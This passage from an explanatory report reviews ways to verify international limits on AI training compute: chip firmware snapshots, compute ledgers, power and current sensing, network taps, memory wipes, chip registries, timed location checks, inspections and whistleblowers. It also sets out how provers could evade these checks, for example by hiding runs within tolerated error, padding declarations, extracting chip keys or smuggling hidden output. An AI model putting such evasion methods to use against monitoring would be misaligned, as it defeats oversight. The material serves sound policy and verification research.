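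Older chips are a growing problem. When Shavit wrote in 2023, the industry had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. It has now sold millions. Chips that accept only signed firmware might just need an update, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that some verification mechanisms could work this way. But the chip would have to reject earlier firmware that lacks logging, or the owner could reinstall it. It would also have to prove when it received the update, or the owner could wait to install it until the day before an inspection. For chips without the necessary security features, Shavit proposes permanently attaching a processor that has them.

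Even if a chip accepts only signed firmware, whoever signs the firmware can undermine the snapshots. This is normally the chipmaker, which could secretly help its own government by signing a version that skips some of them. Shavit recommends open designs for the chip's security components, so that foreign experts can look for hidden weaknesses. The experts would also need to confirm that the factory followed the design. Baker and colleagues propose checking this by taking random chips apart layer by layer and scanning them. They add that the verifier could approve firmware instead of the chipmaker. However, few states would want a rival to control the software on all their AI chips.

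Accidental flaws may be as serious as deliberate ones. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's trusted-hardware technologies in 2024. A flaw in the circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so correcting one could mean replacing millions of chips.

The design also burdens people who never come near the limit. Inspectors can't tell from a shard how large its run was, so the prover must be able to produce a transcript for every run on a sampled chip, even a failed experiment that lasted an afternoon. Since the prover can't predict which chips inspectors will choose, it has to store checkpoints, data and settings for all its training until the inspection is over. Shavit leaves open whether a prover could show more easily that a chip was involved only in a short run.

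### Chips on sale and later designs

No chip sold by early December 2026 appears to log weight snapshots. In April, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and classed Shavit's logging scheme as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the needed features: secure boot, remote attestation and a count of its own operations. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the hardware mechanisms most needed for treaties, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years.

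Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of an independent record that the prover has to explain, but they change what it contains or which device makes it. Baker and colleagues replace random snapshots with certificates, which the chip's system software would issue for every job to record which code and data produced which weights. The software would also count the certificates so that the prover couldn't delete one unnoticed. This covers all of a chip's activity instead of a few moments a month, but the software has to analyze each job well enough to describe it correctly. Inspectors would still have to examine random chips for tampering.

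A separate processor, outside the AI chip's control, could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes placing this processor beside the chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed such devices as lacking a working prototype.

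*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers what such a processor could check without requiring developers to change their code. The processor might track clock cycles, power use, patterns of memory use and the number of chips involved. Developers might also have to supply details of their programs. A developer who cheated would then have to keep a false account consistent across all these sources without knowing exactly what the processor checks.

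Other proposals don't use snapshots. Cankaya and colleagues designed a traffic recorder that frees the verifier from having to trust the AI chips' own logs. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that they could run finished models but not take part in large-scale training. The draft leaves better monitoring technology to future research.

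Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the pattern of current during permitted work. A program that had learned only this pattern then detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test involved only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the method can fail without warning if the prover contaminates the original recording. The method also has a narrower purpose than a snapshot, because the current can reveal that a chip is training a model when its owner says it isn't, but not which model or on what data. Such a sensor could therefore help to police exempt chips, but a treaty that allows some training and forbids the rest would still need evidence about the weights.

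### A developer that switches logging on voluntarily

If a chipmaker offered snapshot firmware, a developer could use it to support its account of a released model. The chips would log hashes of their weight shards at random moments, and a third party would receive the hashes immediately, committing the developer to its weights throughout the run. An auditor could later replay segments of the training transcript and check that they produce shards matching the logged hashes. With an open-weight model, the auditor could also replay the last segment and compare the result with the published files, linking the chips' record to the model people download.

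A customer who cares only about that model would need logging only on the chips that trained it. The developer could choose which chips to log itself, because it wants to provide evidence about that run.

To show that it trained nothing else, the developer would need the sampling guarantee, which doesn't hold if the developer chooses which chips to enrol. The formula assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any of the *C* chips, including those in the forbidden run. In the example, the run needs 3,819 of the 100,000 chips. A developer could enrol the other 96,181, more than 96% of its stock, and present this as near-complete coverage. None of the enrolled chips would be involved in the run, so inspectors would have no chance of detecting it even if they examined them all.

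## How can compute be accounted for, so that no run goes undeclared?

Compute accounting might reveal an undeclared run without the special firmware that weight snapshots require on every chip. The verifier calculates how much computing a data centre's chips could have done in a month, subtracts the time they stood idle and the time that declared jobs needed, and asks the prover to explain the remainder. A large secret run should appear in that remainder because it takes a lot of chip time. The method applies only to data centres that the verifier already knows about, so it serves subgoal 2A.

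Baker and colleagues consider compute better suited to accounting than datasets and algorithms, which take up little space, because high-end chips are fairly specialised and large clusters of them are bulky. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and running models. It is harder to say how precise the figures can be.

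### A month's ledger

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. In 30 days they could perform at most

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Chips never sustain their maximum speed, so it is easier to keep the ledger in chip-hours. An invented month might look like this:

| Entry | Where the figure comes from | Chip-hours |
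|---|---|---|
| Available | 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Idle | Power meters | −500,000 |
| Declared training, 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Replay of samples; chips assumed to reach 40% of maximum speed | −5,000,000 |
| Declared use of finished models, 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Replay of samples; 20% of maximum speed | −1,250,000 |
| Declared climate simulation | Replay of samples | −90,000 |
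| Unexplained | | 360,000 (5%) |

The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 500 chips working all month, or all 10,000 working for 36 hours. At full speed, this gap amounts to 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a month. If it recurs every month, the total passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in the eighth month and reaches 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> after a year.

A verifier who accepts a 5% gap as measurement error therefore can't rule out a run of that size. In general, the largest run that fits within the tolerated error is

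*H* = *ε* × *u* × *N* × *v* × *T*,

where *ε* is the tolerated share of chip time, *u* the fraction of maximum speed that the hidden run reaches, *N* the number of chips, *v* their maximum speed and *T* the length of the run. For the 10,000 chips in the example, a hidden run would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after the following times:

| Tolerated error | At full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
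| 1% | 39 months | 96 months |
| 5% | 7.7 months | 19 months |
| 10% | 3.9 months | 9.6 months |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 4.8 months |

Because the error is a percentage, a country with more chips could hide a larger run. If a country had a tenth of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's July figure, again counted as H100-equivalents, an unexplained 5% would be about 101,000 chips. That is enough to complete the frontier-sized run of 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP described earlier in roughly 100 days. The prover would find this capacity awkward to use if it were spread over odd hours at many sites, but a verifier could hardly count on that. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Baker and colleagues therefore think that monitoring from outside the chips, with its limited precision, is best suited to the early years of an agreement.

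Keeping a running total makes it easier to distinguish a steady leak from random error. If each month's error is random, with a standard deviation of 5% of capacity, the errors partly cancel, and their sum after 12 months has a standard deviation of 5% × √12, or about 17% of one month's capacity. A steady 5% leak would by then total 60%, which is about 3.5 standard deviations and unlikely to be chance. But a running total doesn't help with an error that is always in the same direction, such as one from a wrong assumption about efficiency, because it adds up just as a leak does.

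### How long should a declared job have taken?

Replay can confirm that a declared run involved 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but not that it took 5 million chip-hours. For that, the verifier has to estimate how efficiently the chips worked:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per chip-hour × efficiency)

One chip-hour is 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at full speed and 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at 40% efficiency, so the run of 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs 5 million chip-hours. If the prover reached 44%, the run took only 4.55 million. The prover could then have spent about 450,000 chip-hours, more than the whole unexplained remainder, on something else, and the ledger would list them as training. At 36%, an honest prover would have needed 5.56 million chip-hours and would have to explain a gap of about 560,000.

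Efficiency is hard to estimate this closely. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. They suggest estimating it from similar known runs or a detailed model of the job, then assuming a high figure so that a prover can't hide a run by pretending to be inefficient.

Assuming a high efficiency creates a problem for developers who really are inefficient. Solar Open 2's published figures imply an efficiency of just under 7%, so a ledger that assumed 40% would account for only about a sixth of Upstage's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier could help such a developer speed up its training. Between rival states, this would mean giving a competitor technical assistance, though they suggest the competitor could pay for it.

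The verifier also has to check the chipmaker's figure for maximum speed, because a chipmaker that understated it would give its own government hidden capacity in every data centre. The verifier could check the figure roughly by comparing the chips with known ones, or precisely by taking some apart.

### Counting operations with a power meter

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used:

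operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is the power a chip draws at time *t*, and *E* is the number of operations it performs per joule. For example, a chip that draws 700 watts while performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second performs about 5.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> per joule. If its meter records 504 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, it has performed about 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

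The difficulty is that *E* varies with the number format, the amount of data the chip moves to and from memory, and the clock speed, because power rises faster than speed. The weather also affects it. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

As a result, one power reading may fit several jobs. In an example from Baker and colleagues, readings from two servers show that the first did either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and that the second did either 200 of A or 100 of B. A prover that did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second could declare only 100 of each, hiding half of its work. To prevent this, they would accept only declarations that assign jobs to servers in a roughly efficient way.

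Repeated operations complicate the comparison. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. The usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter and token leaves out these repeats. Repeating the entire prediction step adds 2 operations, for a total of 8. If a verifier ignored repeats, a quarter of the operations of an honest developer that repeated the whole step would be unexplained. But a developer that repeated nothing could hide extra work equal to a third of what it declared if the verifier always allowed for 8. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on a maximum ratio. Banning repeats would remove the uncertainty but make training substantially less efficient.

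A prover can also pad its declared compute, for instance by listing the same job several times or including useless calculations. Verifiers can look for near-identical jobs and require them to be rare, since an efficient operator would save a result and reuse it. They can also ask for intermediate results, which are harder to produce without doing the work. Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations buried in the code to be the hardest padding to detect.

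Precision also depends on where the meters are. A few ordinary meters can measure the power used by a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract what cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment use. One meter per chip would be more accurate, but might require changing the servers and installing millions of devices worldwide.

### Recognising jobs by their current

A verifier can avoid some of these estimates by checking whether the pattern of a chip's power use fits the declared job. The verifier then marks chip-hours in the ledger as explained only if the pattern fits.

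Two recent experiments took this approach, both using a Rogowski coil, a loop clamped around the power cable that senses changes in the current. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and running a finished model. The detector, fitted only to a reference recording of permitted work, flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including those disguised by five methods. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would easily notice that omission but could miss secret training during the reference recording, so it would want to make the recording on a machine it controls.

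*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers more kinds of work. Its measurements come from an H200 chip hosted by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. They include 17 models, each recorded in ten separate runs of normal operation and ten under each of three forms of training. They also include recordings of 25 non-AI states, such as idling, and 680 recordings of attempts at evasion. The probe did not register steady current, so a sensor of this type can help identify a job but can't replace an electricity meter.

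Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence for a rate. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, though, the verifier would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raise alarms at the same time. If each false alarm lasted three seconds and they occurred independently, about one chip would be in false alarm at any moment, while a secret run on 500 chips should set off hundreds of alarms together. However, a software update or another cause that affects many chips could do the same.

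### Network taps, replay and memory wipes

Meters and coils measure how hard chips work and what kind of work they do, but verifying a treaty may also require knowing which model they run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, are not enough to guard against covert development. A verifier who needs more detail can install network taps, which record the data passing between machines.

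Taps on the connections between individual chips would capture the most data, but these links carry terabytes per second, and some use proprietary technology that the manufacturer would have to redesign. Taps between servers are easier to fit because the traffic is closer to 100 gigabytes per second, but they don't capture what happens inside each server. Even at that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps have to save only random samples or hashes. If the traffic is encrypted, the prover also has to supply the keys, at least on computers it supervises.

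*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps gather evidence and the prover commits to its records in advance. The verifier later picks records at random and checks them on disconnected computers. The evidence can identify each forward pass, which is one calculation of a model's output from an input.

Even with good recordings, a verifier might not be able to tell whether the cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Chips receive low-level instructions that look unlike the code a developer writes, so the verifier has to match the two and confirm that nothing else ran.

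The replay would take place on a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the computers so that the prover can't falsify the results. To keep its code and weights inside, the prover controls the surrounding room, supervises the operators and limits what they may take out, and it may also need to shield the room against radio signals. If the parties agree on the tests beforehand, the prover can check that a result contains only, for example, a pass or a fail.

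The cluster can be fairly small. Replaying 1% of the AI work in the example ledger would take 62,500 chip-hours, or 87 chips for a month. Ideally these chips would be the same type as the prover's, but the verifier may suspect that such chips contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest also having the prover convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, and comparing the results.

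Non-AI jobs need their own checks. A verifier can replay a simulation from one saved state to the next, much like a segment of training. The outputs of some jobs, such as cryptocurrency mining, are easy to check without repeating the work, and the prover can openly disclose jobs that aren't sensitive. The verifier can also consider whether a job makes sense for the company. For example, Baker and colleagues would find it suspicious if a major AI developer claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

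Memory wipes instead remove the results of undeclared work. The verifier sends a server enough random data to fill its memory, then checks that the server can return it. If the memory is full of random data, it no longer holds the weights of a secret model. The eight chips in an H200 server have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which would take 11 seconds to fill at 100 gigabytes per second. The verifier would also have to wipe the server's ordinary memory and disks, and the server would then have to reload the model it is allowed to run.

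An accurate ledger also makes training transcripts harder to forge, because a prover that spent as much compute on a false transcript as on the original run would have to account for the extra compute too.

### Stopping all training or allowing some

A treaty could require monitored chips to run only finished, permitted models. This is called inference-only verification, because inference is the use of a model after training. The treaty could instead allow training within limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP per run, and verify that each run stays within them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its verification plan starts with inference only and adds verified training later.

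Inference is much easier to check than training. The verifier has a list of permitted models, so it doesn't have to judge whether a novel training method is allowed. Small rounding differences don't build up over months, because every answer starts from the same weights. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and describe a fairly simple way around each. For example, developers can use whole-number arithmetic, which makes the order of additions irrelevant. Inference also doesn't normally involve the repeated operations that complicate the accounting for training.

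There is also an economic argument for developing verification tools. A treaty signed today to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down because the tools aren't ready, as David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. Working tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers while training remained paused. David, who disclaims expertise, thinks this would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely.

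Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against staking most technical and political effort on that approach, partly because governments might not accept it. Lui does not consider it useless, but notes that verifying training, though arguably more demanding, would allow some training to continue. A government that wanted to keep training models for medicine or defence, or to correct faults in existing ones, might reject a complete ban on training. If researchers had developed only inference-only verification by then, negotiators would have nothing else to offer.

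Inference can also be a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates attempts at a task through ordinary inference. A prover could generate these attempts on monitored chips and adjust the weights elsewhere. It could also train another model on a permitted model's answers, known as distillation.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how strict monitoring would have to be to prevent covert training. With today's training methods, any one of these measures would probably be enough:

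- **Accounting for more than 95% of computation.** Chips would have to prove that nearly all of their work or memory went to permitted tasks.
- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** This would erase new weights before the prover could copy them in full to the machines that run its models.
- **Recomputing outputs very precisely.** Hidden messages could take up at most 0.01% of the output. A data centre that sent out a billion words a day could then smuggle out the equivalent of about 100,000.

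According to the post, no known prototype met any of these thresholds. Its guess was that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that worked around them, unless AI greatly sped up the research. A year might help, since governments could use it to build better verification.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes another way to check inference. With its FlashProve system, a provider commits to a model and then proves cryptographically that the model produced each response. These proofs could replace replay for checking the inference declared in a ledger. They would not account for the remaining compute, because a chip that trains a secret model produces no response to prove.

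An inference-only rule also leaves a prover with many working chips. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026) discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that this stock is "dry tinder", because its owners could quickly put it to forbidden use if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger. It would also be simpler to verify because, as Baker and colleagues note, a verifier enforcing only an ownership cap doesn't have to monitor what the chips do.

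Larsen also estimates that with a tenth of the compute for research, a period of rapid AI-driven progress would take about six times as long (80% range 3.5 to 8). Extending that relationship to a hidden 5% of compute gives roughly ten times as long (range 5 to 15). On this estimate, a secret programme kept within a 5% tolerance would progress much more slowly but would not stop, and the prover might still complete a single large run.

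A comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. But these audits would be a weak substitute, because auditors can learn little from a finished model about how its developer trained it.

### Two pilots

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two hardware projects that could contribute.

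| | Amodo | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A rack of Nvidia H200s with network taps | Racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster |
| Purpose | Recompute samples of the work to check declared outputs | Test verification mechanisms against deliberate attacks |
| Status | Pilot system in development | Testbed in operation |

Amodo's checks use DiFR, a method for comparing recomputed outputs with the originals. The company is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and network traffic hashing. It describes the equipment and plans for both projects but reports no measurements from either.

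Inventors tend to test their own systems gently, so Lucid's arrangement gives authority over the test plan to a government-funded red team whose job is to defeat the mechanisms. The red team also publishes the results, including negative ones. Both pilots work with racks of chips, while a treaty would have to cover data centres with tens of thousands of chips. Success would show that the taps and replays work with real equipment, but not how small an error a verifier could achieve across a whole data centre.

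### A ledger that a developer could publish

A developer could voluntarily publish a ledger of this kind alongside a model. It would list the chip-hours available during the project and divide them among the main run, failed runs, smaller experiments, synthetic data and other work. Readers could then see, for example, how much of the chip time went into the released model, which the single total in a model card leaves unclear. The cloud provider could confirm the total, and an auditor could replay samples of the declared jobs and report how many chip-hours remain unexplained. The developer could keep its code and data secret, although competitors would learn something from how it divided its compute.

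The ledger would be good evidence about the clusters it listed, but the developer would choose which clusters to list, as with voluntary snapshot logging. Suppose the developer reported on 10,000 chips, accounted for every hour, and trained another model on 4,000 chips rented from a different provider. The ledger would still balance, because those 4,000 chips would be in neither the total nor the declared work.

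A state could carry out undeclared runs in a hidden data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the planners think inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If that share applies to Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain unaccounted for.

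## What do inspections and chip registries add?

A verifier can try to rule out hidden data centres (subgoal 2B) in two ways. It can track every new chip from the factory onwards so that none disappears, and search for hidden data centres that already exist. Both methods need inspectors to confirm that registered chips are where they should be and to enter suspicious buildings.

### From factory to owner

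A chip registry is a list of AI chips that gives each one's serial number, type, location and owner. The most fully worked version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Monitors at the factories record each new chip, starting with the manufacture of its processor and memory.
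2. They follow the chip through packaging, testing and assembly into a server, until it reaches a declared data centre.
3. The state where it is installed enters it in a register and updates the register at least every 90 days.
4. Anyone who wants to move or sell the chip gives 14 days' notice, and inspectors may watch the transfer.
5. If the chip breaks, it stays on the list until inspectors have overseen its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and keep them.

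The verifier can then look for a gap:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips in transit − chips destroyed

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips. Of these, 970,000 are registered, 10,000 are in transit, and 15,000 were destroyed while inspectors watched. The other 5,000 are missing, so the verifier knows to look for them but doesn't know where they are.

Counting chips at the factory is practical because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. To check whether a factory reports its output honestly, Wasil, Reed and colleagues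 (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors estimate its maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. China's chip industry is growing, so a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well.

### Chips that the registry misses

Factory records don't help much with chips that are already in use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further tracing will leave around a million chips unaccounted for, about three times as many as the Plan A estimate implies. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the stock, although it looked only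 for large sites.

According to the draft agreement, old chips are still worth tracking down even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

Smuggling and resale add to the gap. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. The true number is very uncertain because researchers must infer it from detected schemes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade, company and Chinese government records to trace some of the likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

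### Checking a chip's location from a distance

One way to detect a diverted chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × round-trip time.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer, because the reply can't arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

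The method fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine near the server can then answer for the chip. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Timed replies are therefore more useful against smugglers than against a state.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared this method with GPS, inventory software, and inspections by video or by post. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them.

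The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December 2026. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose the method, and the options include facility inspections, timed replies and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted attestations, the location checks would also rely on companies' own statements.

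The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately said they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

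Even a reliable location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A developer can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without moving any hardware, and a registry would list only the chips' owner. US export rules have begun to address such data centres. Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) reports a new rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

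### What inspectors do

Physical inspections provide evidence that a remote check can't, such as signs that someone has opened a chip's casing. An inspection of a declared data centre might proceed like this:

1. **Choosing the chips.** Inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the registry and tell the owner as late as possible. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware away beforehand.
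2. **Confirming their identity.** Inspectors compare the serial numbers with the registry and look for chips that aren't on it. Labels are easy to copy, so each chip should also sign a random number with its factory key.
3. **Looking for tampering.** They examine the seals, circuit boards and firmware, and may take a few chips to a laboratory.
4. **Reading the logs.** Inspectors copy any weight snapshots or other activity records.
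5. **Checking the site as a whole.** They compare its total computing power, chip models, security measures and training records with the declaration.

Wasil and colleagues list most of these checks, but add that inspectors would probably need some form of activity log to detect forbidden training. Without logs, an inspection can show that a chip is present and intact, but reveals little about how it was used in the past.

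Inspectors could work in the data centre or have the sampled chips sent to a neutral laboratory. Working on site avoids transport and lets them see the surroundings, but it brings a rival's experts close to secret equipment. A laboratory has better instruments and keeps the inspectors out of the building, but the chips would have to travel in sealed containers, and someone would still have to confirm for the inspectors that the owner had removed the right ones.

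Routine visits are useful only at sites the prover has declared. Inspectors might stay permanently at the most sensitive of these (continuous monitoring). To enter an undeclared building, the verifier needs the right to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit based on a suspicion. The main purpose is to find out whether the building contains AI chips at all. Inspectors should be able to tell once they are inside, because server racks and cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else.

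Even a day's notice of an inspection matters more at small sites, where chips are easier to remove. Sixteen chips fill two eight-chip servers, which fit in a van, while ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers, which would be hard to remove overnight while inspectors watched the exits.

### Methods that need less permission

Inspections depend on the consent of the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the cooperation they require and list ways a state might evade each one.

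| Cooperation needed | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None or very little | Satellite and aerial images | Underground sites and concealed cooling |
| | Whistleblowers | Secrecy and small teams |
| | Energy monitoring | Sites that hide their power use |
| | Customs data | Older or domestically made chips |
| | Financial intelligence | Shell companies |
| Access to the suspected state | Data-centre inspections | Hidden hardware and altered logs |
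| | Chip-factory inspections | Undeclared production |
| | Inspections of AI developers | Hidden code, or work done elsewhere |
| Rules for chip hardware | Location tracking | Faked locations |
| | Automatic reports of forbidden use | Modified firmware |

Methods that need little permission can find a large building or an unusual shipment, but reveal almost nothing about the software the chips run. They are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The hardware methods could be more precise but need further development. Nvidia has sold a simple forerunner, graphics cards that detect when someone uses them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

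### Finding a hidden data centre

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is easy to spot. The table below combines *How to Catch a GPU*'s analysis of visible signs with the training speed assumed in the draft agreement (8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum speed). The last column uses the frontier-sized run of 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from the discussion of weight snapshots.

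| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with major power lines | 3 hours | 41 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 11 years |
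| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 112 years |

Satellites can help prevent frontier-sized runs, because any site that could finish one within a few years is large enough to look unusual. They can't enforce a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, since a site that looks like a hotel could exceed it in under two weeks.

The evidence on how small a data centre can be and still be detected is thin, and comes mainly from one program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but none of these results involves a state trying to hide its data centres. If a state actively conceals them, *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000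 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records can narrow the search because AI data centres draw a high and steady load, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites, and an older estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. A verifier could check a list of that length, but lowering the threshold to 1 megawatt could add many thousands of sites. The verifier would also have to get accurate records from the local utility or obtain them by spying.

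### People who know about a secret run

A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and researchers, any of whom might disclose it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. Each could expose a violation under any of the four subgoals. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start soon. It is unclear how well any of the three would work against a determined state.

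Each extra person in a conspiracy adds another chance of detection, as each extra false step does in random replay. If each person independently reports a violation with probability 0.5%, the chance that at least one reports it is 92% for a project with 500 people and 22% for one with 50. The real chance could be much lower, because a state can select loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families.

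Money and protection may encourage people to report. A US programme for reporting financial misconduct gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues report that three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But the US government wants to hear about these violations, whereas a state running a secret project would treat the same disclosure as treason. The draft agreement therefore obliges its members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though the whistleblowers would still have to get out of the country.

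Regular interviews would give staff a chance to speak without having to contact the verifier themselves. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so someone who wanted to expose a secret project might have to do it in front of an official from the state running it.

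Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's consent, but their findings are hard to share. An agency that explains how it learned about a site may lose its source, and other governments have little reason to accept a claim without an explanation.

### How the draft agreement combines these methods

MIRI believes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. Its draft treaty is correspondingly strict. The United States and China would lead a coalition, with a technical body to run the monitoring and an Executive Council to oversee it. The main limits are:

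| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
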